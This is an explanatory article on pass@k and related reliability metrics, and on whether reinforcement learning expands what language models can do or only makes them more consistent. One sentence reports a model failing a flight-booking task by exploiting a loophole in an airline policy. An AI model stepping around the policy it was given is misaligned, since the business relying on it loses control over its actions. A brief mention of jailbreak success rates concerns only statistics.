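# Pass@k and benchmark ceilings: telling new abilities in AI models from better consistency

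## Why a higher score can mean two different things

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in a field such as mathematics or programming, with a procedure for marking the answers. The usual headline figure is accuracy, the percentage of problems a model gets right. Accuracy depends on both which problems a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. To separate the two, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and report measures such as pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

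A model might score 30% on a benchmark and then 60% after more training. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* to distinguish "capability expansion" from "efficiency improvement". Capability expansion is a gain in ability, where the model solves problems it never solved before, while efficiency improvement is a gain in consistency, where it succeeds more often on problems it already solved some of the time.

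Suppose a model's score on a 100-problem benchmark rises from about 30% to 60% after training. If the model gained new abilities, it might have solved the same 30 problems on every run before training and failed the other 70, and now it reliably solves 30 more. If it only became more consistent, it might have had an even chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40, so it got about 30 right on any given run. After training, it solves those 60 every time but still can't solve the other 40. Zhai and colleagues add that a round of training may produce both kinds of gain at once, or neither.

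### Why a model's answers vary

A higher score can reflect better consistency only if a model can get the same problem right on one run and wrong on the next, which language models often do. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. Before each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. One unlucky draw early in a solution can change everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings give less likely tokens more of a chance. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the study behind much of the current argument about training.

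A little variation remains even at temperature zero, which in theory should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests a server is processing together, and so on how busy it is. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated questions at temperature zero, and the mark changed between runs in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed the mark in up to 16.4% of cases.

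The success rate, written p, is the probability that one attempt by a given model at a given problem, under fixed settings, is marked correct. The settings include the temperature, the exact wording, the available tools and the maximum answer length. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by running the model on the problem several times, 64 for example, and counting the successes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a system that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

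A grader decides whether each attempt passes. For a mathematics problem, the grader can be an answer key. For programming, it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults from real software projects, an attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The grader can also be another AI model or a person. In every case, p measures success by the grader's criteria, which can be too narrow. For example, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its Opus 4.5 model failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, even though the loophole left the customer better off.

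### One attempt, many attempts

Pass@1 is a model's success rate averaged over all the problems in a benchmark, which is the accuracy to expect when the model gets one attempt at each. An ordinary benchmark score is an estimate of pass@1. Pass@k is the expected share of problems on which at least one of k independent attempts is marked correct, and it never falls as k grows.

When k is large, researchers often speak of coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once within k attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a programming model, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark above. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% within 250, compared with the 43% that the best system at the time solved with one attempt. The model received no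 further training between the two measurements, so the extra 40 percentage points came from problems it could already solve, but only rarely.

Consistency is how often a model solves a problem that it can solve at least sometimes. DeepSeek-Coder's was evidently low.

Because coverage counts only problems solved within a stated number of attempts, it can miss problems that a model solves rarely. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) gives the arithmetic for 256 attempts. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100 on a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once, while a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance. An evaluator who stops at 256 would most likely record that the second model cannot solve the problem, when the result shows only that it did not solve it in 256 attempts.

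A score cannot pass 100%, and the real limit may be a little lower if the answer key contains mistakes. As test-takers approach the highest attainable score, the differences between their scores shrink. This is called the ceiling effect. For example, two students with full marks on an easy exam may differ greatly in skill. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns evaluators about "saturated" benchmarks, which no longer separate the high scorers. Once a model solves every problem in a benchmark at least some of the time, any further rise in its score has to come from consistency, because there are no unsolved problems left to add. Anthropic recommends keeping such tasks, which once measured "Can we do this at all?", to measure "Can we still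 do this reliably?"

### Two models with the same score

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem in a benchmark. Model B has a success rate of 1 on half of the problems and 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, so a table of accuracies would show them as equal.

If each model gets eight attempts per problem, model A misses a problem only when it fails all eight times. The chance of that is one half multiplied by itself eight times, or 1 in 256, so its pass@8 is 99.6%. Model B's pass@8 is still 50%, because it solves the same half of the problems every time and never solves the other half. Under a stricter test in which all eight attempts must succeed, B ranks higher, with 50% to A's 0.4%.

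| Attempts per problem | A: at least one correct | B: at least one correct | A: all correct | B: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 50% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |

Which model is better depends on the job. Someone who can easily check answers and try again should choose A. Someone who sends every answer straight to a customer might prefer B, provided they can find out which half of the work it does well and use it only for that half. A's advantage also disappears if nobody can pick the right answer out of the eight. Brown and colleagues found this problem in school-competition mathematics, where the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tested majority voting and automatic scoring models, two common ways of choosing an answer without an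 answer key. The largest gain from either method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Milder versions of A and B are common among real models. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by at most two points. They posed each question in five different wordings and ranked the models twice, once counting a question as solved if any of the five answers was right and once only if all five were. The two rankings disagreed for 53% of the pairs. The widest split was between two neighbouring Meta releases, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, on a test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points, yet the older model was 10.0 points ahead when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. Answers vary more across different wordings than across repeats of the same wording, so repeats would probably have shown a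 smaller split.

A strong model's lead over a weak one can also come partly from consistency. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with a much smaller one, Tmax-9B, on command-line tasks. The large model led by 17.7 points with one attempt per task and by 8.0 points with 32. So more than half of the original gap came from tasks that the small model could do but usually failed.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

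Researchers continue to dispute whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities or makes them more consistent. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this training method. The model attempts a problem, an automatic grader checks the result, and the model receives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and, in most versions, the text of failed attempts less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way on mathematics and code, with a reward of 1 or 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes. To find out what the training did, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before the training stage under study. The base model may have had only its initial training on large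 amounts of text, or other training since.

Both readings fit how RLVR works. A model in RLVR learns from its own attempts, so it learns very little from a problem on which every attempt fails, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out. This suggests that the gains are in consistency. But practice on one problem may carry over to another, and a model that gets better at each step of a long task may start finishing tasks it never finished before.

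Two papers from November 2026 report opposite changes in the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that it had not solved before training, and failed one that it had. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an experiment costing about three dollars in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so if the test had only 30 problems, the fall amounts to a single problem.

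### Who needs to know

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mainly adds consistency affects how developers should spend their money. Zhai and colleagues argue that if it adds abilities, it makes sense to invest in better reinforcement learning and in methods that push a model to explore. If it mainly adds consistency, the base model sets the limit, so the effort should go into the earlier training and its data.

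If the rise from 30% to 60% on the 100-problem benchmark came entirely from better consistency, more of the same training will add nothing, because the model already solves 60 of the problems every time and never solves the other 40. A forecaster who mistook the rise for new ability might expect the next round of training to reach 90%.

People who deploy AI systems care about the pattern of failures. A company can plan around a system that always fails on the same known tasks, for instance by giving those tasks to staff. Planning is much harder when a system fails on a different tenth of its work each day. The two systems can have the same accuracy, as Princeton University told the US standards agency in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues from the same group tested 15 models on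 two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Besides consistency, though, their reliability score includes how well a system copes with disturbances and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

A single attempt can mislead a risk assessment in either direction. A model that carries out a dangerous task once in a hundred tries looks harmless at pass@1, but a determined user can try a hundred times. Harmful slips by a model that normally behaves well are just as easy to miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put the same prompts to a model repeatedly, and its estimates of the failure rate started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of samples. The estimates rose because rare failures tend not to turn up in the first three tries, not because the model became more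 dangerous on later runs.

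## How pass@k is estimated and how it grows with k

A model with success rate p on a problem fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. Evaluators have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts, and substituting the observed success rate for p gives estimates that are too low on average.

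### Where the metric came from

Scoring a system on several tries comes from program synthesis, the field that studies how to make computers write programs. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line plan in ordinary language, into C++ programs. They reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials. Each trial meant compiling a candidate program and running it on test cases. The rate was 25.6% when the system used only its top translation of each line, and 44.7% when it could search through 100 candidates. The system worked down a ranked list and never tried the same program twice, so the trials were not independent.

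OpenAI researchers gave the metric its present form two years later. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the programming model Codex and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Current models score far higher, but researchers still use the paper's formula for estimating pass@k.

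### The unbiased estimator

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success. This gives the right answer on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100, and used all of them in the estimate.

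Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. The estimator is the answer to a simple question: if someone picked k of those n attempts at random, how likely is it that the pick would include a success? There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate for the problem is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

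With 10 attempts, one success and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 126 of them leave out the success. The estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the one that worked. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice of k attempts includes a success, so the estimate is 1.

An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. This one is unbiased because any five of the ten attempts are five independent attempts, so the probability that all five fail is (1 − p)^5. The estimator averages over all 252 such groups. The groups overlap, so they provide much less information than 252 separate experiments would, but the overlap does not bias the average.

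Chen and colleagues showed that putting the measured success rate, c/n, straight into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is consistently too low. This "plug-in" estimate is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, or 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 for the same data.

Substituting the measured rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the curve is concave. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens as p rises. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, gives its slope as k(1 − p)^(k − 1), which falls from k at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. The errors in c/n cancel out on average, but their effects on the estimate don't, because an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

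An example with two attempts shows that the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − observed success rate)^k, is too low on average. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5 and k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the plug-in estimate is then 0. Half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 0.75, and in the remaining quarter both succeed and the estimate is 1. The average is 0.625. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, so its average is 0.75.

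The bias shrinks as n grows, so under the plug-in formula a model can score higher just because it was given more attempts. For a problem with p = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 40%. The plug-in estimate averages about 34% with 20 attempts and 39% with 200, while the unbiased estimator averages 40% with either. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the StarCoder model used both sample sizes, 200 for openly available models and 20 for models they reached through a paid service.

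The estimator requires n to be at least as large as k, and when the two are equal it reduces to the crude all-or-nothing count. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the largest k of interest. Estimating pass@k for a k larger than n is a forecast that depends on assumptions about how the success rates are distributed.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, because changing the temperature changes the model's success rates. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. A pass@k curve measured at one temperature may therefore understate what the model could achieve at large k with a different temperature.

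### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Models A and B in the earlier example had the same pass@1 but very different pass@8, so evaluators can't calculate one from the other. Success rates on real benchmarks also vary from problem to problem. Three of the HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts at each, the model is almost certain to solve the first two at least once but has only a 39% chance of solving the third.

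With 100 attempts per problem, 70.2% of HumanEval problems were solved. If every problem had had the average success rate of 28.8%, just 20 attempts per problem would have solved 99.9% of them. The actual result was lower because much of the average came from easy problems, where extra attempts added little.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use an example with two kinds of task. A system succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass@1 is 35% and its pass@5 is 75%. A system with a success rate of 35% on every task would reach a pass@5 of 88%. Because pass@k is a concave function of the success rate, for a given pass@1, the more the success rates differ between tasks, the lower the pass@k.

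Evaluators have to apply the estimator to each problem separately and then average the results, and the ranking of two systems can change as k grows. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a case in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Letting the models choose the order often matched or beat writing strictly left to right at k = 1, but left-to-right writing pulled ahead as k increased. With 1,024 attempts per problem, one of these models solved 21.3% of HumanEval problems only when it wrote left to right, and 0.6% only when it chose the order.

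### From exponential to power law

On any single problem with p above zero, each extra attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts have failed by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, the share of problems left unsolved falls more slowly. Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that coverage kept rising throughout that range. On a set of school-competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. If its success rate had been 0.27% on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

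For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to k raised to a fixed power. The fit was weaker in some cases, most visibly on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems where a proof-checking program marks the solutions. In other cases coverage stayed at zero. For example, none of the Pythia models solved any problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts at each.

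In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how exponential decay on every problem can add up to a power law overall. They reanalysed the Pythia results on 128 mathematics problems and confirmed that each individual problem followed the exponential curve. The slow overall growth came from the many problems with very small success rates. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems whose success rate p is well above 1/k and few of those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, so the growth of coverage depends on how the values of p are distributed near zero.

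Suppose the success rates on a benchmark have the density 0.5·p^(−0.5) between 0 and 1. The share of problems with a success rate below x is then the square root of x, so 10% of the problems have a success rate below 1 in 100, and 1% have a rate below 1 in 10,000. Pass@1 is the average success rate, which is 33%. After 100 attempts at each problem, the model should still have failed to solve roughly the 10% of problems with success rates below 1 in 100. The exact calculation gives a pass@100 of 91%.

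| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k, success rates spread as above | Pass@k, every success rate equal to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 73.0% | 98.3% |
| 100 | 91.2% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 97.2% | over 99.99% |

With the spread-out success rates, the unsolved share at large k is close to 0.89 divided by the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. With equal rates, two more attempts always cut the unsolved share by more than half.

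Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general rule that if the density near zero behaves like C·p^(b − 1), then for large k the negative logarithm of pass@k approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. When most problems are solved, this logarithm nearly equals the unsolved share. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k implies a density of that form. In the example, b is 0.5. For Pythia, they fitted values of b from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest, so doubling the number of attempts cut the negative logarithm by about 13% for the smallest and 23% for the largest.

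The same reasoning explains an exception. In a separate experiment on jailbreaking (getting a model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse), the attackers' success on most models followed a power law in the number of attempts. Against one Llama 3 model, it rose faster than any power law. Every request in the test succeeded against that model within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve.

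It is hard to say which problems a model "can" solve, because a benchmark with this sort of spread has no natural value of k at which the solvable problems run out. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability, however small, would eventually solve everything. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid the word "coverage" for a related reason, because it suggests that each problem either is or isn't solved. A curve that is smooth up to 10,000 attempts may still never reach 100%. If the success rate on some problems is effectively zero, the curve must level off, though this may start only beyond the range that anyone has tested.

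### Error bars on a small benchmark

Many mathematics benchmarks in this field have very few problems. On a 30-problem contest, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. At large k, most problems are either almost certain to be solved or almost certain not to be, so pass@k tends to change in steps of about that size.

There are two sources of error here. The first is luck in the attempts, and making more of them reduces it. The second is the choice of problems, since a different 30 from the same pool would have given a different score. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of a measured pass@1 as

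(V + W/n) / M,

where M is the number of problems, n is the number of attempts at each, V is the variance of the success rates between problems, and W is the average of p(1 − p). More attempts shrink only the second term. For 30 problems drawn from the density used above, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 8.6 points with one attempt per problem and 5.5 points with 64. It never drops below 5.4, even with unlimited attempts.

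Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about mathematical ability in general has to include the second source, but someone who cares only about these particular problems can ignore it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a set of important open problems as an example of the latter case.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k for each problem and calculate the standard error from the spread between problems, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. If a model solves 27 of 30 problems at some large k, the standard error is about 5.5 points and the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. Milletarì and Kundu derived exact formulas for the part of the error that comes from the attempts, both for pass@k and for its stricter counterpart, pass^k.

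Comparisons between two models can be much more precise than this if both take the same test. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that score around 50% on HumanEval. With one attempt per question and the two scores treated as independent, the gap must be 11 points to reach the conventional threshold of statistical significance. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

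That helps studies that compare a trained model with its base model, because the two are usually alike. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. When he averaged each task's results over five successive stages of training, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

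### Attempts that are not independent

Every formula so far assumes that the attempts are independent, which isn't always true. If several attempts by an AI agent share a faulty tool or an overloaded server, they tend to fail together. Even a mild correlation makes the estimated average much less precise. If the marks of any two attempts at a problem have a correlation of 0.1, 64 attempts give an estimate no more precise than nine independent ones would.

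Stopping as soon as an attempt succeeds can also distort the results by inflating the measured success rate. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the experimenter always stops at the first success, successes divided by attempts will average 0.69 rather than 0.5. In the jailbreaking experiment, the experimenters repeated each request until one attempt succeeded or they had made 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues, who explain this in an appendix, regard it as a minor correction to their results and suggest a different statistical model to handle it. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance.

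### What zero successes can show

When a model fails all n attempts at a problem, the unbiased estimator of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* says that success rates on hard contest problems are often exactly zero. A finite number of failures can't prove that a success rate is exactly zero, but it can set an upper limit on the rate.

A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. After 1,024 straight failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. This is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, one of the classical methods that *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists for problems with tiny success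 rates.

A model with a success rate at the 0.3% limit would almost certainly solve the problem within 10,000 attempts. Combining results from several unsolved problems gives a tighter limit. If a model fails 1,024 times on each of 20 problems, its average success rate across them is probably below 0.015%. At a rate of 0.015%, the model would still have more than a three in four chance of solving a given problem within 10,000 attempts.

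Suppose a base model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, and the trained model then solves it regularly. Training has raised the success rate from below 0.3% to something much higher, but the 1,024 failures don't show whether the base model's rate was zero or 1 in 1,000. An evaluator therefore can't tell from them whether training created a new ability or made an existing one more consistent.

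### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models. Their alternative starts by assuming that a model's success rate on each problem is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After c successes in n attempts, the best estimate of that rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The model's score is the average of these estimates over all the problems. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. It allows partial credit and can use results from an earlier version of a model as a starting point.

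With the even starting assumption, the method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, provided they all make the same number of attempts. It adds an interval for each model and a rule against declaring a winner when the intervals overlap.

Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of contest problems and counted how many runs it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. On problems from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, their method needed 44.2 runs on average and the best version of pass@k needed 69.5. On a contest from Brown University, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, neither method's ranking reliably settled within 80 runs. With 20 models, the ranking from their own method failed to settle on any of the four sets.

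Models with similar success rates take many runs to tell apart under any method. In a simulation with 30 problems, two artificial models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 runs, the better model ranked higher 83.7% of the time, and it took about 199 runs to separate the two with 95% confidence.

The comparison with pass@k is a little unfair, however, because the "final order" was the order by average accuracy over all 80 runs, so a method that tracks average accuracy was bound to reach it sooner. Pass@8 measures something different, and a model that is behind on average accuracy may really be ahead on pass@8. The results are a good reason not to use pass@k as a noisy stand-in for accuracy, but they don't show that it fails to measure what a model can reach in several attempts. The credible intervals also account only for chance variation in the attempts, not for the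 choice of problems.

The uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely before any attempts, also works poorly for large k. If a model has failed a problem 1,024 times, this prior gives an expected 50% chance of at least one success in another 1,024 attempts, while the unbiased estimator gives zero. With no successes observed, the 50% comes largely from the prior, and accepting the zero means treating the failures as proof that the model cannot solve the problem.

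## Metrics of reliability, and how consistency becomes ability

When k is large, pass@k gives a problem nearly the same credit whether the model solves it in 5% of attempts or in all of them. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99.99% in both cases. To measure consistency, evaluators need metrics that require more than one success.

### Counting problems by success rate

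Cover@τ, which Dragoi and colleagues proposed, is the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1. Cover@0.8, for example, is the share of problems that the model solves at least 80% of the time. A plot of Cover@τ against τ runs from the share of problems the model solves at least occasionally, when τ is just above 0, to the share it solves every time, when τ is 1.

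Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. Take a problem with success rate p. The expression k(1 − τ)^(k − 1), added up over all thresholds from 0 to p, gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the problem's chance of at least one success. So each threshold carries a weight of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1), and a problem collects the weights of all the thresholds it meets. The share of problems that meet a threshold is Cover@τ, so averaging over the benchmark gives

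pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The weights form a probability distribution, Beta(1, k). When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve.

Beta(1, k) is also the distribution of the smallest of k random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If we draw one such number for each attempt and count the attempt as a success when its number is at most p, then at least one attempt succeeds exactly when the smallest number is at most p. The smallest number tends to shrink as k grows, so a large k puts almost all the weight on very low success rates. For k = 8, 95% of the weight lies below τ = 0.31. For k = 256 it lies below 0.012, and for k = 1,024 below 0.003.

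If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. So if two models' pass@k curves cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too. But Cover@τ curves can cross when pass@k curves don't. In the earlier example, model A beats model B on pass@k for every k above 1, although B is ahead on Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5.

Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@τ more informative than pass@k. This is true for any single value of k, but the pass@k values for all k together determine the whole distribution of success rates, so the full curves of the two metrics contain the same information. Cover@τ is easier to read but harder to estimate. For example, a problem with a true success rate of 0.75 should not count towards Cover@0.8, but with ten attempts there is a 53% chance that eight or more succeed and the problem is counted anyway.

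### Requiring every attempt to succeed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the expected share of problems on which all k attempts succeed. The metric suits customer service, which τ-bench simulates, because every customer needs a correct result. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test must follow a written company policy while it changes orders or bookings. The grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

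If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, all succeeded. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25% on the retail tasks.

If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. Its actual pass^8 was higher because some tasks were much easier for it than others. Uneven success rates raise pass^k but lower pass@k. Like pass@k, pass^k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, but it gives more weight to high values of τ than to low ones. For k = 8, 95% of the weight lies above τ = 0.69.

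The gap between pass@k and pass^k is still wide in current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 with 58.31% and second on pass^20 with 46.89%, so most of its successes came from tasks it solved in all 20 runs.

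These pass^20 figures are a little too high because the evaluators raised each observed success rate to the 20th power instead of using the unbiased estimator. Their method counts a task with 19 successes in 20 runs as 0.36 of a task, when it should count as zero. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total, but its published pass^20 is 11.75%.

Pass^k can also stay the same while an agent gets better at some tasks and worse at others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task.

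### Partial thresholds and majority votes

Pass@k requires at least one of k attempts to succeed, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced G-Pass@k to cover the range between them. It is the expected share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of k attempts succeed. G-Pass@k equals pass@k when τ is close to 0 and pass^k when τ is 1. For a fixed τ, it approaches Cover@τ as k grows. A summary score, mG-Pass@k, averages G-Pass@k over all values of τ above one half.

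Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on LiveMathBench, a set of contest and exam problems, and calculated G-Pass@16. When each model gave one answer with the randomness switched off, GPT-4o scored 44.8% and Mistral-Large scored 41.6%. When all 16 attempts had to be right, GPT-4o fell behind, with 22.2% to Mistral-Large's 32.9%.

Majority voting uses consistency to choose an answer. The model makes k attempts and submits the most common result. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote succeeds when more than half of the attempts are right. With five attempts, a success rate of 0.6 then becomes 0.68, and a success rate of 0.4 becomes 0.32. As the number of attempts grows, the first approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Extra attempts don't help on problems where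 the model tends to give a particular wrong answer most often, which helps explain why thousands of extra samples improved voting so little in the experiment by Brown and colleagues.

The metrics can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model C has a success rate of 0.6 on each of the ten problems in a benchmark, while model D has a rate of 0.95 on five of them and 0.1 on the other five.

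| Metric | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Pass@5 | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| Majority vote of 5 (at least 3 correct) | 68.3% | 50.4% |
| G-Pass@5 with τ = 0.8 (at least 4 correct) | 33.7% | 48.9% |
| Pass^5 | 7.8% | 38.7% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

C leads on every metric that three or fewer successes out of five can satisfy, and D leads on the stricter ones.

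### Trained models at two thresholds

Dragoi and colleagues used Cover@τ to compare five RLVR methods, each starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested on problems that differed from the training problems. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, they trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication, then tested on integration. In OMEGA, a set of generated mathematics problems, they averaged results over five kinds of task.

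| Model | Reasoning Gym: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.67% | 55.67% | 39.67% | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 59.66% | 66.00% | 48.67% | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GSPO | 56.14% | 57.67% | 48.00% | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| PPO | 57.94% | 60.00% | 55.67% | 18.38% | 22.66% | 13.68% |
| KL-Cov | 58.55% | 62.00% | 56.33% | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |
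| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 43.98% | 51.67% | 34.00% | 17.02% | 20.94% | 11.94% |

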